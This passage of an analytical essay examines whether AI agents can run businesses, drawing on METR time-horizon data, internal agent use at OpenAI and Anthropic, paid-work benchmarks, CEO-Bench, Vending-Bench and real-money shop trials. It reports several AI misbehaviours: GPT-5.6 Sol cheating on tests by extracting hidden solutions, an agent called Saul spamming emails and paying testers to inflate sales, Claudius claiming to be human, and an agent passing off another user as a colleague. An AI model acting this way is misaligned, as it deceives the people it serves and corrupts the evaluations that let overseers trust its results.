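| Beneath every employee | The employees themselves | An accountant's agents do his spreadsheet work | Everyone becomes a manager, and the lowest jobs disappear |
| Beside human teams | Existing managers and executives | A vice-president at a furniture company brings in AI teams | There may be fewer employees, with broader jobs |
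| Between executives and staff | Top executives | AI connects a chief executive with her engineers | More information reaches the top, and decisions become more centralized |

In the "beneath" scenario, agents begin as interns that need supervision. Eventually each employee has AI managers, accountants and lawyers, and acts as the board of a small AI company. Each of these small companies might meet OpenAI's definition of level five. If so, AI could reach level five thousands of times inside organizations that people still run, and people might not notice when it first happened.

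The share of work that AI does would also be a poor measure of how close a company was to level five. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of an accountant's tasks, so a 40-hour week's work takes her four hours. If the company then wants ten times as much analysis, she works 40 hours again. AI now does 90 percent of the work, but the company employs as many accountants as before and they still make the decisions. Asirvatham and Mokski accept that this outcome requires people to keep adding something of value and customers to want much more of the product.

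Their most interesting claim is that broad AI is harder to build than narrow AI but easier for a company to adopt. A narrow tool does part of someone's job, so that person has to learn the tool and reorganize their work around it. An AI that can do a whole team's work requires much less of this, because an executive can give it the work directly and it adapts to the company. If they are right, AI-run companies could follow AGI faster than the slow spread of earlier technologies would suggest.

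Current agents don't adapt to companies very well. In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick describes a five-month Google study in which an AI agent worked as a member of more than 20 real teams. The agent had its own account and could act without being asked. It did a lot of useful work, but it also shared an unfinished poster that its owner hadn't wanted anyone to see, and bothered senior people with minor problems. When an engineering lead told it in front of the team to stop talking, it privately messaged the lead to ask to take that kind of feedback "offline". Mollick also cites a benchmark in which an AI often gave a pushy teammate what they wanted at the team's expense.

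None of these mistakes suggests a lack of ability at the task itself. A company staffed only by AIs could avoid some of them, since no colleague would be embarrassed by a draft. But it would still have human customers, suppliers and regulators, and an agent that gives in to whoever pushes hardest would be a bad negotiator.

Mollick thinks AI companies may fix some of these problems soon. He sees a wider obstacle in the design of AI products, which mostly serve one person at a time. A company that gives 10,000 employees a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts and gains no organizational advantage. Executives have told him about teams of two or three people that became ten to a hundred times more productive and then caused conflict with other departments. These anecdotes come from companies that adopted AI aggressively, so they are weak evidence about the average company, but they fit Asirvatham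 and Mokski's claim that organizations struggle to absorb AI one worker at a time.

### Tests based on making money

Some people avoid the distinction between AGI and level five by making business success the test of AGI. In a March 2026 interview with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, podcaster Lex Fridman proposed that an AI would qualify as AGI if it could run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars (Geo.tv, 2026). Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." His examples were agents that create a viral web series, a digital influencer or a social app that briefly attracts millions of users. He added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "zero percent".

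On Huang's own account, then, AI has reached AGI but cannot build a large company that lasts. His examples also show why a company's value is a poor test. Suppose 100,000 agents each release one app, and each app has a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a huge hit. The chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63 percent.

A reporter who looked only at the winner would see an AI that had built a billion-dollar business, even though most of the result came from the number of attempts. The same thing happens with human founders, but investors can at least ask whether a founder has succeeded before.

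Huang's "zero percent" is an opinion. Building Nvidia would also be an unfair standard for AGI, because 100,000 randomly chosen people would have close to zero chance of doing it too. The remark is more informative as a reply to Patel. Nvidia has fewer than 100,000 employees, so if Huang is right, today's agents lack something that adding more agents won't provide.

Mustafa Suleyman proposed a more specific test in 2023, before he joined Microsoft. An AI would receive $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would research what sells, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate the contract and run the marketing. A person could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman called an AI that could do this "artificial capable intelligence" and expected it to arrive before AGI. OpenAI's scale, by contrast,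 puts organizations last, at level five. However, a web shop is a much smaller organization than most people imagine at that level.

Suleyman's test has a clear result, but one pass would not prove much, because it could be luck. A gambler who stakes $100,000 on a fair bet that pays $1 million wins one time in ten. More generally, a strategy that only breaks even on average can reach $1 million at most 10 percent of the time, unless it can lose more than its original stake. If a developer ran 20 break-even agents, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 88 percent. Three passes in a row by the same agent would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 1,000.

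Failing the test would show even less about AGI, because very few competent shopkeepers could multiply their money by ten within a few months. A fairer test of the ability to run a company would give agents and experienced human managers similar businesses to run for several years, then compare how many of the businesses survived and how much they earned.

### Legal authority, liability, capital and trust

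The law might still prevent an AI from running a company even if it had the ability. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. British law requires at least one director to be. A board could follow an AI's advice on every decision, but the directors would keep their legal duties. These laws prevent an AI from holding all the offices that run a company, but they don't prevent it from reaching level five if that means doing the work of an organization.

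Some legal scholars think there are ways around such rules. American limited liability companies are more flexible than corporations, and Shawn Bayern has argued that the law could let a person set one up, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it. Others dispute that courts would accept this.

Liability creates a different problem. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger incorrect information about bereavement fares. The airline could afford the damages. An AI-run company with $10,000 in the bank could not pay for a million-dollar accident, and fear of prison or personal ruin would not restrain the agent in charge. Neely argues that an AI can fill a role but that a named person has to answer for the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to have a lasting cryptographic identity linked to a responsible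 owner, because long chains of delegation make it hard to tell who caused harm. They concede that this infrastructure does not yet exist at the scale needed, and that people can copy or forge identifiers.

Banks and investors often rely on a borrower's record or a personal guarantee, and a new agent can offer neither. Ability is harder to separate from permission here than with legal barriers, because human founders also have to win over sceptical lenders as part of running a company. A law requiring a human director would stop even a perfect agent, but a good agent could gradually build a record of paying its bills. If an AI-run company cannot raise money, investors may be prejudiced, or they may have correctly noticed that the agent is unreliable.

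Researchers could partly separate these explanations by running the same business twice, once with the agent on its own and once with a person who signs whatever the agent decides but gives no advice. If only the second business survived, the main obstacle would be permission. If both failed for similar reasons, the main obstacle would probably be ability. Suleyman's test already works like the second version. The comparison would not isolate trust completely, because the person's reputation might persuade suppliers who would refuse to deal with an AI.

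Simulations remove more of these obstacles. An agent in CEO-Bench begins with $1 million and full control of the company, and it does not need a bank or a regulator to accept it, so law and mistrust cannot explain why every language model that Chen and colleagues tested did worse than a set of fixed rules. At least in that simulated market, the models of mid-2026 still lacked the ability to run a company well.

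## From benchmark tasks to long, unstructured work

The models that did worse than fixed rules in CEO-Bench can complete programming tasks that would take a person a day or more. Most of the work of running a company takes longer and is less clearly defined. METR has the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle, and since September 2026 OpenAI and Google have published figures on what agents accomplish in their own offices. METR's figures and the companies' figures differ by a factor of ten or more.

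### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that researchers needed human times because no single test has questions easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. The original study therefore combined 66 steps that take 1 to 30 seconds with longer problems, some of which take an expert eight hours, and used human working time as the common scale.

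METR then gives the tasks to an AI agent and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

- **p(t)** is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t.
- **h** is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.
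- **β** determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 0.8. Both horizons measure how long a task takes a human, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in one hour.

| Model | Date | Horizon at 50 percent | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
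| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper limit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No reliable value | 11 to over 270 hours, depending on scoring |

The last usable measurement on this set of tasks, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, is at least 16 hours at 50 percent success and about 4 hours at 80 percent.

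To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 already solved some of the hardest tasks, so few were left to mark its upper limit. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, so one more success or failure among them can move the estimate a lot.

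OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions more often than any earlier public model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR puts the model's time horizon at about 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, and considers neither figure reliable.

The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions about the human times. If those times were all wrong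 in the same direction, by as much as two people usually differ, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at 50 percent success, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

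The models did badly on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's task-length trend therefore covers work that a program or a clear standard can check, and there is no similar trend yet for work that depends on judgement.

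### From a 16-hour task to a working year

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. An employee who got half of their assignments wrong would soon be fired. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon by an amount that depends on how failures are distributed.

The simplest assumption is that the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of work. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of surviving h hours, its chance of surviving t hours is (1/2)^(t/h). To find the length at which it succeeds with probability S, solve for t:

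t = h · ln(S) / ln(1/2).

With h = 16 hours, a constant risk gives horizons of 5.2 hours at 80 percent and 14 minutes at 99 percent. Mythos Preview's measured 80 percent horizon was somewhat shorter, at about 4 hours. GPT-5 fell proportionally further below the prediction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's horizons on METR's older set of tasks were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, whereas a constant risk would give 44 minutes at 80 percent.

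The assumption fails because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI. Some short ones defeat it completely, and some long ones contain nothing it finds difficult. METR's curve allows for this. If it passes through 80 percent at 4 hours and 50 percent at 16 hours, then β = 1, and the two assumptions compare as follows:

| | Constant risk per hour | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
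| Horizon at 99 percent | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Horizon at 80 percent | 5.2 hours | 4 hours |
| Chance of finishing a 40-hour task | 18 percent | 29 percent |
| Chance of finishing a 2,000-hour task | About 2 in 10³⁸ | 0.8 percent |

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Success on a task that long is either practically impossible or just very unlikely, depending on the curve. METR has no tasks near that length, so we can't tell from its data which curve is more accurate.

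A year of work also differs from a single 2,000-hour task because people notice mistakes and repair them. At a constant risk with a 16-hour horizon, an agent makes a mistake that would be fatal if uncaught about once every 23 hours, or 87 times a year. If a person or another program catches 90 percent of these in time, about nine still get through, and the chance that none does in a year is 0.02 percent. At 99 percent, that chance rises to 42 percent, and raising it to 80 percent requires catching 99.7 percent. METR's horizons already account for mistakes that the agent repaired during the test, so these catches must come from additional checking.

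The arithmetic is too pessimistic where mistakes do little harm. A company can survive a misfiled invoice, and an ordinary employee makes far more than one error a year. It is too optimistic where one mistake causes others or goes unnoticed for months, as when customers leave because of an earlier cut in support. METR's own researchers have said that very few of their tasks punish a single mistake, a point Witkin uses against them in *Against the METR graph*. He also notes that the tasks involve no other agents and seldom require managing a limited resource. Success on the benchmark is clearly not enough to show that a model can do a real job, but Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about the automation of real jobs, since a model that fails well-defined tasks would hardly do better on vague ones.

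### AI's share of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has published the most detailed records of real work. By mid-August 2026, its research organization ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, the agents' total was still below the human total. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running by an agent, whether or not the work succeeds. The organization still rarely used agents for high-level planning, and OpenAI said that people "still set research priorities and judge results", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*.

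Over the six months before the September report, the agents also needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours, according to irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026).

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied even more by type of work. The table combines figures taken directly from the report with others cited in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication,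 analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, while the other rows are specific jobs.

| Type of work at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 percent |
| Answering technical questions | 72 percent |
| Communication | 69 percent |
| Analysis | 58 percent |
| Building research infrastructure | 43 percent |
| Launching training runs | 35 percent |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29 percent |
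| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25 percent |

In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 points, while switching from monitoring a training run to writing code for the systems that run models lowered it by 54 points. A time horizon averages over such differences, so it is a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular job.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents anyway. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. An assistant that fails half the time can be worth this much if its user can quickly tell which results to keep.

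The main ideas still came mostly from people. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the index is weaker evidence than a record of completed tasks.

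METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published a separate report on November 5. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thinks AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. Staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assistance rather than agents working alone, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

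Employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is compatible with a much smaller effect on the company. If AI makes a fraction f of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/12).

A speed-up of 1.9 requires f to be only about 52 percent. The other 48 percent, which might include waiting for experiments or deciding what to try, then takes up over nine-tenths of the time the work still takes. Employees may also have overestimated their gains, since the figures came from informal polls and interviews.

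### Naam's comparison with the graphs

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that these records show the graphs are badly misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. He then extrapolates from the models' scores on the capabilities index to the horizons METR's scale would predict, using a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80 percent horizon. The predicted horizons are 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google. The 80 percent horizon measured for Mythos Preview, 4 hours, is 15 times his OpenAI estimate, though OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October.

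OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, and draw METR's type of curve through the two success rates for each month:

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| At 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, even though his figure includes an upward adjustment. His claim that the 80 percent horizon has grown slowly also holds up. But the 50 percent horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is not very far from METR's trend. On this calculation, agents at OpenAI got much better at long tasks while continuing to fail a minority of short ones. The 80 percent horizons are less certain because they are much shorter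 than the tasks used to estimate them.

OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers who learn which tasks agents do well will give them more of those tasks, which raises the success rate even if the model has not improved. If researchers instead give better agents harder problems, the success rate understates the improvement.

METR and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had anticipated part of the discrepancy, as Naam acknowledges. METR's times come from people with general programming skills, and someone who knows the particular field can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, one hour on its scale could equal up to ten on METR's. A full tenfold correction would reduce Naam's gap at OpenAI from 33 times to about 3, and would turn the 2 hours 13 minutes at 50 percent into 22 hours,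 about half of the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. Naam replies that the discrepancy is larger than tenfold, which is true at 80 percent, but most of it could still come from whose time is counted.

### Tests built from paid work

Several benchmarks use tasks that people do for money, and their results depend heavily on how the work is scored. In the original GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from dozens of occupations, experts compare an AI's finished document with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index uses completed freelance projects and tests whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. A model can produce a spreadsheet that looks as good as a professional's but that a client would reject because some of the formulas don't work.

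The most recent comparisons come from OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026):

| Test | How it gives credit | OpenAI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, 122 professional assignments | Partial credit for assignments with several steps | 5.5 points above Anthropic's Fable 5.2, at about 5 percent of the cost |
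| GDPval v2, longer projects in consulting, finance and design | OpenAI's internal assessment | 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-AnalystAgent, questions about real spreadsheets and reports | Correct on all five attempts | 62.5 percent |
| Harvey LAB-AA, legal work from several documents | Must meet every requirement, with zero for a material factual error | More than twice Fable 5.2's pass rate |

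Partial credit can overstate how useful an agent is when it nearly finishes its work. Suppose an assignment has ten requirements and the agent independently has a 95 percent chance of meeting each one. Its average partial credit is 95 percent, but it meets all ten only about 60 percent of the time. A client who has to find and fix the missing item may save little by using the agent. The comparison with Fable 5.2 is also slightly uneven, because Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 assignments.

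Requiring five correct answers out of five measures consistency, which matters more to an employer than a lucky success. If all the questions were equally hard, a score of 62.5 percent would mean that Astra answered correctly 91 percent of the time on a single attempt. The same score could also mean that Astra always gets 62.5 percent of the questions right and always fails the rest. An employer would much prefer the second pattern, because they could learn which questions to keep away from the agent.

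Falling costs can make up for some unreliability. A company could buy about twenty attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra at an assignment in Agents' Last Exam for the price of one attempt by Fable 5.2. If an agent succeeds 35 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts include at least one success 88 percent of the time. Repeated attempts help a great deal when a program can pick out the right answer, but if an expert has to read all five versions, the work mostly shifts from writing to checking.

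*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides a check on the developers' own numbers. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office and compared their work with the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch is one small research organization, but a company would apply the same kind of standard.

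### Ability, context and organization

The gap between models' performance on benchmarks and in offices has three possible causes. The models may lack an ability, they may lack information that employees have, or companies may organize work in a way that wastes what the models can do.

How a company is organized explains why faster tasks don't make the whole company equally fast, but not why the tasks fail. By October, OpenAI's agents ran for about 46 hours (5.7 workdays) per researcher per day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. TechRadar reports that assignments which look finished often contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix, so human attention soon limits how much work agents can complete. Better procedures, such as having other agents check the work first, could ease that limit, but they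 would still need to catch nearly all the serious errors.

Missing context probably explains more of the numerical gap. If familiarity can make a person ten times faster, an agent that starts each task as a newcomer is at a large disadvantage to an employee who has worked there for three years. Missing context would also help explain why agents do worst at writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. Agents are very good at self-contained programming, but this code has to fit a large private system. As Lee observes, workplace tasks are connected to other tasks and people, and the goal may change along the way.

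Missing context doesn't fully explain why the models do worse than people, though. The models in METR's tests also did worse at judging philosophical arguments, where all the information needed can be on the page. OpenAI's researchers likewise think they are better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue and at recognizing poor code, data and writing. Such failures of judgement matter more as work gets longer, because an agent that can't recognize poor work won't repair it.

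Missing context therefore probably explains much of the difference in measured hours, and missing ability most of the trouble with open-ended work. A company could test this by giving an agent every document and message that an employee has seen and comparing the two on the same assignments. The agent should catch up if its only problem was access. If it still did worse, that would point to a missing ability, the lasting learning from experience that critics of scaling emphasize. New employees rely on this kind of learning in their first few months to find out which of the documents they were given are wrong.

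## Experiments in which AI agents run a business

Researchers have also given agents whole businesses to run, some simulated and some with real money and customers. The simulations cover up to 500 days. Real-money trials in which agents had to find their own customers have lasted about three days at most. The shops that have run for longer depend on people for premises, capital and physical work.

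### CEO-Bench

In CEO-Bench, an AI agent runs NovaMind, a simulated start-up that sells software subscriptions, without human help. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 days. If cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. The agent has 34 tools for jobs such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can also query 19 tables of company data and write its own programs to analyse them.

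The simulated market has 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a private budget and a minimum quality they will accept at a given price, and cancels when no plan meets that standard. The agent never sees these numbers, and competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three finished above $1 million, even in their best run.

| Player | Best final cash | Bankruptcies in three runs |
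|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | Not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| The other 12 models | Less than $0.08 million | Four of them failed every time |

Most models lost money because NovaMind has to pay for advertising, development and servers up front, while subscriptions bring the money back over months. In Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before it began to grow. The agent has to keep spending on the right things while its balance falls. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put less of their advertising money into the best channel for each customer group than they would have by choosing at random. Fable 5 spent 88 percent of its development budget on improvements for particular groups, which competitors copy slowly,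 while Grok 4.20 spent 11 percent. Opus 4.7 instead made the mistake of cutting its spending early to protect its cash, and it never grew.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and every model they tested still finished with less cash than it started with. They take this as a sign that the models are weak even at short-term goals. But Fable 5 was down by more than a third on day 30 of a run that later made millions, so a model that invests early can do badly in a 50-day test and well in the full one.

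A related weakness is that the scoring counts only the final cash, so winding the company down before the run ends is a reasonable strategy. A real owner would also care whether there was still a business. Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Of the three profitable runs, only Fable 5's still had customers in the last week.

The simple rule that beat all the models sets three fixed prices and serves one customer group. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, another $750 a day on advertising to them. It adjusts server capacity to recent use and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research and never negotiates.

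However, the rule had two advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it for the full 500 days, with the same random seed that the models faced, and reported the best. The rule also buys advertising on the channel that the simulator's own table ranks best, while the models have to work out the best channel from sales data. The comparison shows that a simple strategy worth $15.8 million existed and that no model found a better one. No people played, so it doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

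The scores also changed a lot between versions of the paper. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported the first version, from June 2026, in which Fable 5 made $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million. All three beat the rule, whose score has not changed. In the July revision, GPT-5.5's best completed run ended with $33,000. The revised paper doesn't explain the change, which is a good reason not to rely on any single score.

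Three runs per model are also very few. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of its three runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 91 percent for its true bankruptcy rate.

The newest model in the paper is GPT-5.6 Sol, which predates GPT-6 Astra. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark from October, offers a later comparison with fixed rules. Its agents manage a network of vending machines, and every restock requires a paid visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a rule for controlling inventory. (Another benchmark, *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), is also called CEO-Bench, but it tests decisions about dividing up a company's resources in 13 scenarios, with one attempt at each.)

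### A simulated office and a simulated vending machine

Earlier tests covered less of a company's work. TheAgentCompany, which Frank Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, made agents employees of a simulated software firm and gave them 175 tasks, such as changing code, filling in forms and getting information from simulated colleagues. The best agent in the 2025 version completed about 30 percent of them. One agent couldn't find the right colleague in the office chat, so it gave another user that colleague's name. The test gave the agents each task and never required them to decide what the firm should do, so even a perfect score would have shown only that an AI could be a good employee.

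Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up founded by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gave an agent a small but complete business to run. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the agent operates a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock the machine, searched for a support team that did not exist and announced by email that the business had closed. The simulation continued, and the agent sent an emergency message about "unauthorized fees".

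The current version gives the agent $500 and a simulated year. It adds complications such as adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries, and averages the final balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The table compares scores from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* in September 2026 with results on CEO-Bench. Fable 5's vending score comes from Chen and colleagues.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2, average balance | CEO-Bench, best run |
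|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not in the paper |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Not in the paper |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $70,620 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | About $5,700 | $12.6 million |

GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money by 31, but Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times as much.

The three models with scores in both columns rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks. Opus 4.7 tends to spend little and wait, which is probably an advantage with a vending machine, where profits accumulate through steady restocking, but is disastrous for a start-up that has to invest before it earns anything. The reversal could be partly chance, and it doesn't hold for every model tested on both benchmarks, because GLM 5.2 did worse than Opus 4.7 on each. Still, it is a reason to doubt that either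 score measures a general ability to run a company.

### Shops with real customers

In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs moved from the simulation to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this experiment, called Project Vend, an agent named Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money at first, gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

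Anthropic then gave the shop newer Claude models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. At the same time, it made Claudius follow fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. By Anthropic's own account, most of the losses stopped, but the AI chief executive was little help. A kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices had a similar pair of agents and started with $1,000. According to Futurism, the agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business went broke.

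Petersson told Fortune (2026) that within six months the Anthropic shop was doing so well that it became "a bit boring", and that after a year he didn't think people could do much better. He is describing his own company's experiment, and checking his comparison with people would require a person to run a similar shop for the same customers. Those customers were unusual because they worked for an AI company. They may have enjoyed testing the agent's limits, which costs the shop money, but they may also have bought things out of curiosity.

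Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents made all the business decisions, including what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, while people did the physical work. Andon Labs' staff helped with ordering and restocking, for a fee, when an agent asked. This arrangement is close to an AI chief executive with human workers.

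Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. The $100,000 would cover the rent for about 13 months if Luna spent it on nothing else, so the shop could stay open for much of a year without being viable. Observer reports that the founders want to learn what the agent can and cannot handle, and aren't seeking retail profits.

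Petersson says agents at the company's stores and cafés now hire staff, manage supply chains and pass government labour inspections without a human making the decisions. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports that a café agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales. These tasks and the sales figure don't show whether the businesses can cover wages and rent.

### Businesses that had to find their own customers

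Bottleneck Labs, a small company that tests agents, gave them real money and let them look for customers on the internet. Its *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first run. GPT-5.6 Sol, under the name Saul, took over GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users, for 24 hours. It had $350, an email address and full control of a Mac mini. Bottleneck Labs told it to grow the business "as much as possible, now".

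Saul found several ways to improve the app but sensibly decided that the app needed users more than new features. It then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it off Apple's and Meta's advertising systems. Towards the end it sent many unwanted emails and changed the price six times in 12 hours, finally making the app free. It also paid $99.50 for a campaign of 50 testers and encouraged them to buy the app to make the numbers look better. The business finished with $250.50, 66 users and no new revenue.

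Some of Saul's problems came from the setup. The service that issued its payment card was broken, and its login for a second card expired. The machine also ran out of memory and froze Saul's work for three hours, although Saul could have prevented that by watching the computer's memory use.

In August 2026 Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and 72 hours each, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors.

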